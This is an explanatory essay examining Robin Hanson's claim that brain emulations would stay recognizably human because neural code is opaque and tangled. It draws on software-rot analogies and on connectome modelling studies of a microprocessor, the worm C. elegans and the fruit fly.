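# Would emulated brains resist deep redesign because their neural code is opaque?

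## What is a brain emulation, and what would count as redesigning one?

A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of one person's brain that behaves as that person would. It is built from a scan of the brain and models of brain cells. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. Science fiction often calls them "uploads", and the economist Robin Hanson has been working out their social consequences since the 1990s. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a world in which ems are cheap enough to displace humans in most jobs. Much of that picture depends on the claim that ems would stay recognizably human for a long time, because people could copy a brain without being able to rework it.

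In the book's first chapter, Hanson defines an em as the result of scanning a particular human brain, recording the features and connections of its cells, and building a computer model that processes signals according to them. An em is good enough if it responds to the same inputs in nearly the same way as the original person, so that one could talk with it and persuade it to take a job. It need not reproduce every detail of the original tissue.

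Hanson usually compares brain emulation to moving old software to a new computer. Suppose a firm depends on a program that runs only on an obsolete computer. The firm can study what the program does and write a new one to match, or it can write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that writing an emulator requires understanding the old machine but not the old program. In an em, the brain's cells correspond to the old machine and the person's mind to the program.

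### Scans, cell models and computers

Hanson lists three technologies needed to make an em. None is good enough yet, but he guesses that all three will be ready within about a century.

The scan has to record each cell's type, location and connections. Telling apart individual synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One current method is to cut a brain into very thin slices and image each slice with an electron microscope. By the post's figures, a mouse brain takes 80 microscope-years, or 20 microscopes running for four years, while a human brain, which is 2,400 times larger, would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

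A scan records a brain's structure at one moment, and cell models are needed to make it run. For each kind of brain cell, a model must describe how the cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Every neuron also has its own settings, such as the threshold at which it fires and the density of the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. These settings add roughly 1,000 bits per neuron, which is little compared with the wiring. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* adds other requirements: certain non-neuronal cells, chemical influences such as hormones, and the rewiring that happens as a brain is active, without which an em could hardly learn. No existing model has all of these. Researchers have basic models covering every neuron of a worm, a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly, but for the mouse they have only models of particular regions.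 Leaving something out could be cruel as well as inaccurate. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected that most near-miss models, such as those that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, would go mad or attempt suicide.

The last of the three required technologies is plenty of cheap, fast computers that work in parallel. Hanson deliberately left out a theory of how the brain thinks.

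### What an em allows that a living brain does not

Anyone with an em and spare hardware could copy the em. The copy would have the same memories, skills and personality as the original, and the two would become less alike as their experiences differed. One could also save an em and restore it later. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to store an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time (time as the em experiences it). He suggests that an em who became depressed might return to a copy saved before the depression began.

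An em's speed would also be adjustable. Hanson thinks ems could plausibly run anywhere from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, at a cost proportional to speed. He expects the typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human, which means it would experience a week in about ten minutes of calendar time.

The computer running an emulation stores the state of every simulated cell as a number in memory, and an operator can read or change that number. In his 1994 essay, Hanson already describes brain states being "read out" of one machine and "written in" to another. Neuroscientists have nothing close to this access in a living brain, where an implant might record from a few hundred points.

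Together, these abilities would let a researcher make a thousand copies of one mind, alter each in a different way, watch them all for a subjective week, and discard every version that came out worse. This sets aside whether the ems would consent. Such experiments are much slower in animals. Rafal Smigrodzki, who spent several years on a failed search for genes that wire part of the brain, wrote in *sciam blog article* (Smigrodzki 2016), a message to the Extropy mailing list, that altering a mouse and reading out the effects takes six months to a couple of years. Code on a workstation can give first results in five minutes. He did not expect neuroscience to speed up much until researchers could load neural circuits into computers and experiment on them.

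### From copying to deep redesign

People who argue about "modifying" ems often mean different things by it. It helps to order the possible changes by how much of the brain they alter, from none of it to nearly all.

1. Choosing whom to copy. An employer who wants patient accountants finds one patient accountant and makes ten thousand copies. Nobody alters any brain. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs.
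2. Training a copy. One em spends years learning contract law, and her firm then copies the finished lawyer. Her brain has changed, by its own ordinary means of learning.
3. Tweaking a few settings. An engineer turns up the strength of one chemical signal, with an effect like a permanent dose of a stimulant, or turns down the sex drive. Stimulants and sex drive are the examples of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whose review of the book Hanson quotes and answers in *Alexander on Age of Em*.
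4. Enlarging or shrinking a region. Evolution has done this many times. The brain areas that control song are closer in size between the sexes in tropical songbirds whose males and females sing equally, according to a passage that appears in *Hazards of Evolutionary Psychology, Royalty Edition*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. An engineer who wanted an em with a finer ear might add a fifth more neurons to the areas that serve hearing, and would have to decide what each new neuron connects to.
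5. Replacing a region with a different device that does the same job. The primary visual cortex lies at the very back of the brain, and damage to it blinds people whose eyes are perfectly good, as *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* explains. An engineer might delete this region from an em and install an image-processing program that sends the rest of the brain the signals it would have received anyway.
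6. Rebuilding the mind's organization. An engineer takes apart memory, attention and motivation and joins them in a new way, so that one mind follows a dozen conversations at once, recalls all of them word for word, and never gets bored.

On this scale, a tweak changes a few settings but leaves the brain's organization intact. Deep redesign changes the organization itself by removing, replacing or rebuilding major functions. Replacing the visual cortex and rebuilding the mind both count as deep redesign, though a replacement might be so faithful that the em never noticed. Resizing a region is a borderline case. It is close to a tweak if the new neurons repeat their neighbours' connection pattern, and a small redesign if they need a pattern of their own.

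Hanson assumes that ems will be selected, trained and tweaked, and his forecast of em wages supposes that a thousand useful tweaks are available. He denies that anyone in the early em era could usefully reorganize an em beyond that. So the disagreement begins at resizing and is sharpest over replacing regions and rebuilding minds. It also covers how far a handful of tweaks could change an em. Alexander imagines ems so altered by low desire and stimulants that they never want to think about anything except the task in front of them.

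### Opacity and tangledness

Much of the argument uses programming terms, and one small example can illustrate them all. Suppose a company has been running the same payroll program since 1985, and the people who wrote it have left.

Those people typed source code, the readable text that programmers write. A line might calculate overtime pay as overtime hours times the hourly rate times 1.5. Another program then translated the text into object code, the machine instructions that the computer carries out. Object code is a long run of numbers, usually without the names and explanatory remarks that made the text readable.

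Suppose the company has lost the source code. It can still run the program, copy it onto a hundred machines and inspect every number in it, but nobody on the staff can explain which numbers make up the overtime rule. A system is opaque in this sense when people can see and copy its parts but no one can explain how it works at higher levels. An em would be opaque if its makers knew what every cell did but could not explain how the cells together produced a decision or a mood.

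Tangledness means that a system's parts depend on each other so heavily that changing one forces changes in many others. In a tangled payroll program, the sick-pay code uses a figure from the pension code, and that figure depends on when the tax code ran, so a new sick-pay rule disrupts all three. The opposite is modularity, which means that one can change or replace a part with little effect on the rest. A modular payroll program would handle tax in a separate part that takes in gross pay and returns the tax due, so the company could buy a better tax part from someone else.

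Programmers call a program like this one legacy code: old software still in use that is costly and risky to change because few people understand it. Age may be the least important part of that definition. In *On Legacy*, Wenqi He, a research software engineer at the University of Illinois, blames the way additions pile up until nobody understands the whole and a small fault can do great damage. A related term is software rot, the tendency of software to become more fragile and harder to change as programmers adapt it over time. In Hanson's account, as Lemire (2015) summarizes it, the updates themselves do the damage. Each year's tax reform goes into the payroll program as a patch, and each patch depends on existing code. Programmers can reorganize the code into cleaner modules, but *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, a Scalable Path article on Hanson's ideas, says this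 "buys time—not immortality". Hanson thinks something similar happens to minds and expects ems to grow too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries.

Old programs are often both opaque and tangled, but a program can be one without the other. If the company found the source code, with a comment explaining every line, the program would be readable but still tangled. A new employee could trace exactly why a change from monthly to weekly pay requires alterations in forty places, but she would still have to make all forty. If instead the source code stayed lost, but the program had been written to look up its tax rates in a separate table, it would be opaque but easy to adjust. A clerk who understands none of the object code could change one number in the table, run last month's payroll again, and see that only the tax had changed.

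Opacity and tangledness are separate problems in brains too. A complete theory of the brain would end its opacity, but the brain might still be too tangled to alter safely. If the brain were modular, engineers might be able to replace a region without understanding its inner workings, provided they knew what signals went in and what signals had to come out. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, quotes and answers a message in which Hanson attributes both problems to the brain, contrasting "non-modular spaghetti object code" with "modular documented source code". "Non-modular spaghetti" is a claim about tangledness and "object code" is a claim about opacity, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

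### The dispute

Hanson holds that ems would stay near the range of human variation throughout the early em era, which he puts at a year or two by the calendar and several thousand years as a typical em would live it. He argues that evolution left the brain so opaque and tangled that engineers could copy, train and tweak it but not reorganize it. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) does expect the em economy to find larger modifications gradually as it advances. His critics expect deep changes much sooner. Smigrodzki considers the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to be highly modular already. He predicted, in an exchange that Hanson (2016) continued in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, that access to the state of every cell would let ems clear out the clutter while keeping their most important memories and attitudes. Hanson replied that this sounded like wishful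 thinking. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog argued that no company would turn down an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power, and that whoever found such an em could license it to a whole industry.

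## Why does Hanson think emulated minds would stay human?

In *The Age of Em*, which he revised in 2018, Hanson assumes that people can emulate brains, copy the resulting ems and run them at different speeds. He also assumes a limit on redesign. He writes that complex brains remain poorly understood, so ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks". Anyone who could write to an em's memory could rearrange its mind in countless ways, but Hanson claims that almost none of the results would be useful.

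Hanson does not expect the limit to hold forever. In a post about decay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he recalls guessing in *The Age of Em* that people would eventually be able to redesign brains substantially, and that this might start the next age. If so, the claim that ems stay human during the em era is nearly true by definition, because deep redesign would end the era. The claim could still be wrong about timing, since it requires redesign to come after the em economy has doubled many times, not in its first few months.

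### Features that would fade and features that would last

Hanson expects ems to lose inclinations, such as those for art, sex and parenting, more readily than capacities. Ems do not need sex to reproduce, so some might suppress the inclination, as in eunuchs, though he thinks the demand for sex and romantic bonds would probably persist. He thinks ems are unlikely to lose a big human capacity completely, because the brain's design is too complex.

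For example, to make an em care less about music, an engineer might only have to weaken the pleasure she gets from it. But to delete her capacity for music, he would have to find all the circuits that handle rhythm, pitch and memory for tunes, and remove them without harming her speech, which also needs rhythm and pitch.

Hanson leaves fairly generous room for tweaks. In his wage forecast, a thousand useful tweaks and a thousand scanned humans competing for jobs are enough to bring almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. There could be more tweaks to find, because a thousand is only the number at which competition would have had most of its effect on wages. Peter McCluskey, in a 2016 review on his blog Bayesian Investor, takes Hanson to allow moderate enhancements, at most a doubling of IQ, before the returns diminish. Hanson also accepts that ems may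 expand or reduce particular brain regions, and the book briefly discusses a variant scenario with larger changes in brain size.

The allowance does not cover every edit. In *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, Michael Cerullo asked about giving ems a false memory of a long holiday to make them more productive. Hanson answered that implanting false memories seemed mostly infeasible during the early em era. It would presumably be harder than adjusting a chemical signal, because an engineer would have to know how and where that particular brain records a holiday.

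Hanson expects the most entrenched features to last longest: those that support social interactions, those that embody shared standards, and those that humans share with most mammals. Each kind has a plausible reason to last. An em whose facial expressions no longer matched her feelings in the usual way would confuse colleagues who still read faces normally. A shared standard, such as the range of sounds that people use in speech, is worth keeping because everyone else uses it, even if a better one exists. Fear, hunger and sleep are far older than language or planning, and the newer parts of the brain evolved around them and rely on them.

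Only the mammalian features would survive mainly because of how the brain is built. The social features and the standards would last for some time even if engineers could rewrite a brain at will, because an em who changed alone would no longer fit with the others.

### How scarcity shaped the brain

*How Does Brain Code Differ?*, another Overcoming Bias post, is Hanson's fullest account of why brains are hard to rework. He treats the structures in a brain as a kind of code and asks where it would outperform code written by programmers, once both could run on the same cheap computers.

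Hanson starts from observable differences between brains and software. A brain has identifiable parts, but the connections are dense everywhere, and small pieces seldom do anything useful alone. Brains also tolerate local damage much better than programs do. Engineers rely on separating hardware from software, learning from doing, memory from processing, and a memory's address from its content, but brains make little use of these separations.

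Hanson explains these differences with two principles for managing code, modularity and abstraction. Abstraction means replacing many similar systems with a few more general ones. Suppose the payroll program has three routines that round a sum to the nearest penny, one each for tax, pensions and sick pay. Replacing them with a single shared routine makes the program more abstract and shorter.

Human programmers can usually neglect abstraction. A programmer who needs a new function looks for existing code that nearly does the job, and if she finds none, she writes it from scratch. Memory is plentiful, so it hardly matters if her code repeats work done elsewhere in the program. She keeps its connections to the rest of the program few, because a later change could break any of them. Code that grows this way is highly modular but not very well organized.

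A computer can run payroll in the morning and chess in the afternoon because its hardware is separate from its software. In a brain, the wiring is the program, so a new function needs either new cells or a share of the old ones, and brain cells take up scarce space and use a lot of energy. According to Hanson, this left evolution with three ways to add a function: grow more brain, delete an old function, or free some room by representing existing functions more compactly. He thinks a very long and resource-intensive search for compact representations produced code that is "better integrated and abstracted, but less modular, than artificial code".

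Compact code reuses its parts, so if he is right, an engineer who alters a shared circuit to improve one function will also alter every other function that uses it, just as changing the shared rounding routine for pensions would also change everyone's tax.

Hanson's evidence is that the account would explain many facts at once, including why brains are hard to split into small useful units, why they are so good at general tasks, and why their layout seems to be organized by abstraction, shifting gradually from concrete details towards the back to big abstractions towards the front. But he already knew these facts when he devised the account, so the fit is weak support. Another fact he cites, that brains survive local damage, counts somewhat against the account. Hanson suggests they survive it partly because they have more redundancy, yet abstraction, as he defines it, reduces redundancy.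 A brain could have both if it spread each general routine over many unreliable cells, but then space would not have been quite as scarce as the argument needs.

Hanson proposes a test on fresh data. Evolution writes brain code, brains write artificial code, and artificial code writes a third kind, which he calls "code-cubed". A compiler's output is an example. An ordinary program is less integrated than the brain that wrote it, works much faster, and has plenty of empty memory to fill. Hanson therefore predicts that code-cubed will be more modular than human-written code, less well organized and quicker to rot. He points out that when programmers change a program's source code, they run the compiler again instead of editing the old output.

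Hanson had not found data to settle the matter, but a programmer commenting on the post offered examples. Programmers often generate code automatically from a description of a database or another program's interface. The commenter said that such code is well known to rot very fast, and that people regenerate it whenever the description changes and almost never edit it by hand.

This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because programmers can regenerate the code in seconds and would do so even if the old output were easy to edit. Rewriting a human-made program can take years, which is reason enough to patch it instead. To test the prediction, someone would have to make the same series of changes by hand to generated code and to human-written code, and compare how quickly each became unworkable. The commenter's examples also do not show whether generated code is more modular.

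### The argument in order

Hanson spreads his reasoning over the book, interviews and blog posts. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. To make an em, engineers need models of brain cells but no theory of how the cells together produce thought. The first ems will therefore be running before anyone can explain them.
2. People who cannot explain a mind cannot work out a better organization for it in advance. They can only try changes and see what happens.
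3. Evolution packed the brain's functions into circuits that many functions share, so a change in one place has effects in many others.
4. Most large changes will therefore do more harm than good, and trial and error will turn up mainly small improvements.
5. The brain's existing functions are useful, and jobs, tools and colleagues already fit them.
6. Firms compete, so ems that keep these functions will displace ems that have lost them.
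7. So in the early em era, people will select, train, copy and tweak ems, but seldom reorganize them.

The argument has three parts, which concern opacity (premises 1 and 2), tangledness (3 and 4), and usefulness (5 and 6). Hanson tends to combine them, but they support different conclusions, and any one could fail while the others hold.

Suppose neuroscientists work out how the brain produces thought soon after the first ems appear. The brain would no longer be opaque, but its parts would still be tangled and hard to separate. Engineers could plan a deep redesign and estimate its cost, so Hanson could conclude only that the work would be slow and expensive, not that nobody could do it. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson expects larger modifications of em brains to come together with better theories of how the parts work and better ways to separate them, so he seems to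 think that both obstacles would ease at about the same time.

Hanson's case would suffer more if the brain's parts turned out not to be tangled together. An engineer could then replace a region she did not understand and try thousands of variants without disturbing the rest. Opacity would protect only the mind's overall organization, because engineers would still need to know how to join the parts in a new way. Ems with a replacement visual cortex would appear early, long before ems who could follow a dozen conversations at once.

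Opacity and tangledness make human features hard to remove whether or not they are useful, which is why Hanson told Horgan that ems would go on wanting roughly what humans want, even where a desire no longer served any purpose. Usefulness, by contrast, protects only the features worth keeping. If engineers could read a brain and take it apart cleanly, competition would preserve an em's skill at calming an angry client but not her homesickness. Colleagues might still find her perfectly human to work with, though she had lost much of what a person feels in private.

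If many human traits instead turn out to be a nuisance in em jobs, ems would stay human only as long as nobody could change them. Firms would also have strong reasons to pay for research into changing them, and might settle for crude methods, such as suppressing a drive along with some of what depends on it.

One of Hanson's two reasons for thinking emulated minds would be useful is that human brains still earn the vast majority of wages, which he takes as a sign of how general and powerful they are. Progress in ordinary AI could undermine this reason. The book assumes that ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive. If that is wrong, ems might find few jobs, whether or not they stayed human.

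Hanson's other reason is compatibility. *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, on Overcoming Bias, compares human minds to a dominant operating system. A Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wanted her design choices to survive until 2016 should have hoped that Microsoft's systems would stay dominant, because other people would then keep building things to fit them. Likewise, if ems took over most jobs, people would keep designing communication, trade and politics around human-like minds. In *Human Legacies*, Hanson adds that people searching for better ems would mainly look for changes that made ems more productive in existing jobs and relationships. Since most changes would be small, minds and jobs would gradually evolve together.

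A reader of the operating-system post asked what lasting influence horses had on transport that would not have occurred without them. Another commenter suggested that horses' needs were so close to human needs that people did not have to change much to accommodate them. Horses illustrate a weakness in the compatibility argument. They were the best available transport for thousands of years, but this did little to make cars resemble them. Dominance preserves a design only where other things come to depend on its peculiarities. That is plausible for speech and manners, but much less so for the wiring of an em's visual cortex, which no colleague deals with.

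In the same post, Hanson concedes that ems would look for useful ways to take apart and modify emulations, and would have more success than humans would have had without ems. The em economy would therefore fund the research that could end its human-like period.

### Spaghetti code that is well organized

Hanson told Horgan that ems inherit their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", and he used the same image in arguing against Smigrodzki. Programmers use "spaghetti code" as a criticism of code whose paths run in every direction. Yet Hanson says in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* that evolution's code is much better organized than the code people write.

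The two descriptions fit together if "spaghetti" refers only to dependence among parts. On this reading, the brain is tangled because evolution organized it so thoroughly. A program can also be compact and still be very hard to alter. If the payroll program had to fit on a tiny computer, a brilliant programmer might make every routine serve five purposes. The program would take up little space, but it would be hard to update when the law changed, because altering a routine for one purpose could disrupt the other four.

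This leaves some tension within the post. Hanson writes that better ways of organizing a system "carve nature at its joints" and so make modularity more effective. By that standard, a brain much better organized than ordinary software should also be more modular, but he holds that it is less modular. One possible answer is that evolution selected for compactness, which need not follow nature's joints. A compressed computer file is compact, but nobody can edit one sentence of it without unpacking the whole file. But if the brain is only compressed, there is less reason to call it well organized.

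How long emulated brains would stay opaque also depends on how the brain is organized. Researchers would come to understand it slowly if it is a jumble of separate tricks, because they would have to learn each one on its own. If it instead runs on a modest number of general routines used everywhere, explaining one routine would partly explain every function that uses it. Hanson says that abstracted systems are more efficient to modify, because improving a shared routine improves every function that relies on it. His own account of the brain therefore gives engineers reason to hope for a few changes with large, widespread benefits. To keep his forecast, he has to hold that such changes would be very hard to find, or that evolution has already found most of them.

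### Brains that do not rot and ems that do

His claims about rot also look inconsistent. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* says that the old, evolved systems people learn with show little evidence of rot. But Hanson expects each em to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, or, in *Human Legacies*, after a career of "perhaps a century or two". At a thousand times human speed, a subjective century takes about five calendar weeks, so an em era of a year or two could fit five to twenty such careers in a row.

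One claim is about the machinery for learning, which evolution built, and the other is about the skills and habits that a lifetime of learning adds to it. Hanson thinks the learned part rots. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, also on Overcoming Bias, he divides a system into content, which people can add to or change without changing anything else, and architecture, which is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change. An em who has spent 150 years arranging her thoughts around shipping contracts would struggle to rearrange them around something else, even though she was born with the same ability to learn as anyone.

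Species follow a similar pattern, according to his post about decay. Generalist species seem to keep adapting over eons, even though individual animals age and die. If every species lost adaptability as it changed, all living things would eventually descend from a few that had waited in some unchanging refuge, and biologists don't see that. Hanson's preferred explanation is that preventing rot always takes resources, and that the surviving species are those that spent them at some level. He expects ems to handle the problem similarly, by replacing old ems with copies of fresh scans of young humans. This would also help keep ems human, because each replacement would start as an ordinary young person, without any oddities the retired em had developed in its second century.

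It is less clear that ems would grow inflexible at all. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that human minds improve for decades while taking on varied tasks, and blamed their eventual decline on aging cells, which also affect muscle and liver. Nobody can yet tell whether accumulated learning or cell aging causes the decline, because no brain has ever kept learning for a century without its cells aging. If the commenter is right, the makers of ems could easily prevent the decline by leaving aging out of the cell models, the one part of an em they understand. Ems would then not need to retire, but their minds would be no easier to redesign.

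A harder problem for Hanson is that the brain's evolved systems have changed for hundreds of millions of years without rotting, so it must have remained possible to change them usefully all that time. This is awkward for his claim that engineers could do little more than tweak them. He can answer that evolution worked by very small steps, tested on enormous numbers of animals, and that no engineer would commit the resources to do the same. But then the obstacle is the resources that trials require, and trials on ems would require far fewer than trials on animals.

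In his post about decay, Hanson suggests that rot might delay redesign further, and so prolong the age of em, if people had to learn how to make redesigned brains that do not rot. They probably would not have to. Companies already rely on software that rots, and Hanson himself says of such systems in the podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* that "in the end we usually just throw them away". If a redesigned em worked very well for thirty subjective years and then stopped working, a firm could delete it and start again from the copy it saved on the first day. Rot would become a serious obstacle only if the firm wanted to keep modifying the same design and found each new version harder to change than the last.

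## How much of a mapped neural circuit can scientists explain?

Hanson's argument assumes that people could run an emulated brain long before they could explain it or usefully redesign it. No emulated brain exists to test this on, but neuroscientists have complete wiring maps of a few small nervous systems. Such a map, called a connectome, lists the neurons and the connections between them, and researchers have built computer models from these maps.

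Predicting, explaining and deliberately changing a neural circuit are separate abilities that are easy to confuse. Predicting a circuit means knowing how it will respond to some input. Explaining it means showing how its parts produce that response. Changing it deliberately means altering it until it produces a chosen new behaviour. People often have some of these abilities without the rest. A cook may know that a sauce will split if it boils, and that a spoonful of flour prevents this, without knowing any chemistry. A seismologist can explain last week's earthquake but could not have predicted the day or stopped it.

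An emulated brain would be a predictive model of one person. It would be harder to explain if it were opaque and harder to change if it were tangled.

### A chip with a perfect wiring map

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulation is accurate enough to run old video games. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the chip as an animal with three behaviours, the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience. They could check every conclusion because engineers already know how the chip works.

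The researchers first jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a different set of games would have given a different list. A neuroscientist who got the same result from neurons might mistakenly conclude that some of them were specialized for Donkey Kong.

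Other methods also gave misleading or incomplete results. Neuroscientists often ask what a neuron is "tuned" to, meaning which stimulus makes it fire most. Jonas and Kording looked for tuning in the chip's transistors and found some whose switching closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though they knew that none of the examples they examined was directly involved in setting it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip gave rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of how regions influence each other identified some links correctly and missed others. When the researchers reduced the activity to six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but identifying them falls far short of a textbook explanation of how the chip fetches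 an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

Jonas and Kording could predict the chip's behavior perfectly and had unlimited data, but their methods explained almost none of it. This supports Hanson's claim that people could make a working copy without understanding it. But the study only briefly tested a set of methods in use around 2017, and it covered only the first seconds of three games. Jonas and Kording thought damaging transistors would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that knowing to look for an adder would have helped even more. Researchers with an em could control its inputs and repeat the same moment thousands of times.

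The study has less bearing on changing a circuit, because jamming a transistor is about the crudest change possible and nobody tried a useful one. Jonas and Kording do mention a demanding standard that concerns change directly. By this standard, someone understands a brain region if she can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it. An engineer who wanted to replace an em's visual cortex would have to meet that standard.

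### A worm whose wiring does not settle its activity

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. If wiring determined what a nervous system does, this one should be the easiest to predict. Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022). They bred worms whose neurons fire when lit with purple light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds, they switched on one neuron in a worm's head and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,314 pairs, or 6%, one neuron responded reliably enough to the other to pass a strict statistical test.

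They compared these responses with a simulation based on the wiring map. The simulation's predictions were worse than always guessing the average response. Its R², the usual score for such a comparison, was below 0, where 0 is as good as guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

One possible reason was that a wiring map seldom shows how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. The researchers therefore adjusted the strengths and signs in the simulation to best fit the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggested that the map lacked some of the routes signals take.

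Some of those routes don't use wires, because neurons can release molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they do not touch. A neuron called RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it triggered strong responses in three types of neuron that, judging by the map, should barely have reacted. The responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that could not release such molecules normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons whose communication seemed to depend entirely on this kind of signal, and they regard that number as a minimum.

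The worm's wiring map has helped biologists explain several small circuits, including some that link sensation to movement, but they cannot use it to predict how activity spreads through the head. Using the measured responses, the team could predict which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm more accurately than from anatomy. The improvement came from more measurement, without any new theory of how the worm's nervous system is organized.

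Hanson can accept all this, since he asks for both a map and models of how each cell handles its signals. But it is evidence against the view that a wiring scan alone would be enough to make an em. The worms were held still, though, and drifting molecules may matter more in an animal one millimetre long than in a large brain.

### Fly models that predict well

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet models based on its wiring have done much better, at least for particular tasks. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole central brain, with about 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks the total away, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The neurons differ only in their connections and the chemical signals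 they use. The team adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

The team used the model to study feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a particular motor neuron lifts the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. In the model, switching on the sugar-sensing neurons made this motor neuron fire in every run. When the team shuffled the strengths of the connections, the neuron fired in one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

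Next they used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. Its predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no" for every type would have scored 87%, because most types don't lift the proboscis. Across all 164 predictions the team could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding these 106. The 84% is the better guide to its accuracy. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gave the model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the result of the light experiment but not that of the full set.

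The model also made a surprising prediction about a group of taste neurons that earlier work had linked to an attraction to salt. It predicted that these neurons inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from drinking strong sugar solution. Experiments on flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

Some of the model's mistakes come from its simplifications. Every simulated neuron is silent until stimulated, so a neuron that works by quieting an already active cell has no effect. The model therefore missed one cell type that seems to start feeding by quieting neurons that hold it back. It also misjudged a cell type that apparently relies on neuropeptides, one family of the drifting molecules found in the worm. The model leaves out internal states as well, so it can't represent the difference between a hungry fly and a full one.

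Shiu and colleagues could partly explain some of their model's predictions. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, only the group with more synapses activated the grooming neuron, and recordings from flies showed the same. The team searched the wiring for a reason and found three inhibitory neurons that the weaker group also excites and that act on the same grooming neuron. When they silenced these three in the model, the weaker group activated the grooming neuron too. Nobody had yet tested this in a fly, but the wiring map had allowed the team to propose a specific explanation.

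### When the same wiring allows rival explanations

A model of the fly's visual system shows how far such explanations can be trusted. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They took the wiring from maps and set 734 other numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell reacts, by training the model to detect motion in video clips. They used the methods that train artificial neural networks and no recordings of real neurons.

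They did this 50 times and compared the ten best models with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, these models correctly predicted whether each cell type responds more strongly to brightening or darkening, for all 32 types for which experimenters knew the answer. The models also identified the two families of cells known to detect motion.

The best models also provided an explanation. In one type of motion detector, fast excitation and delayed inhibition come from slightly different parts of the visual field. An edge moving upwards reaches the exciting part first, so the cell responds before the inhibition can stop it. An edge moving downwards reaches the inhibiting part first, so the delayed inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. Experiments on flies support this account.

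But in some of the 50 models, the same cell detected downward motion, and in others it was not sensitive to direction at all, even though all 50 had the same wiring and had trained on the same task. The average error was 5.297 for the models that got the direction right and 5.316 for those that got it backwards, a difference of less than 0.5%. In the backward models, two of the cell types that feed the detector had swapped roles. A scientist who had only one of the backward models could have found a complete and coherent but false explanation of how flies see motion.

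A good recording from a single cell type would have exposed the mistake by ruling out the models that don't match it. Sparse wiring also makes a circuit's activity easier to predict. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from only its connections and its task. The correlation between real and reconstructed activity was 0.85 in networks with 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 in networks with 80%. Real brains are sparsely connected, so a map of one should narrow down the possible explanations more than a map of a densely connected machine would.

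Explanations can also start from the wiring alone. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) examines the fly's visual system and proposes that six cell types take part in seeing shapes, a prediction for experimenters to test.

### Bodies for flies and a piece of mouse cortex

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a brain model based on Shiu's to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed and drank from a bowl. Its co-founder described this as the first emulation of a whole brain to produce several behaviours in a body, but the company's account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". The simulated fly cannot form long-term memories. The scan behind the model covered the brain but not the rest of the body, according to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*. Eon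 therefore could not trace the real motor neurons and instead linked the brain's signals to movement patterns in the body model, so the fly's walking is weak evidence that the wiring itself produces walking.

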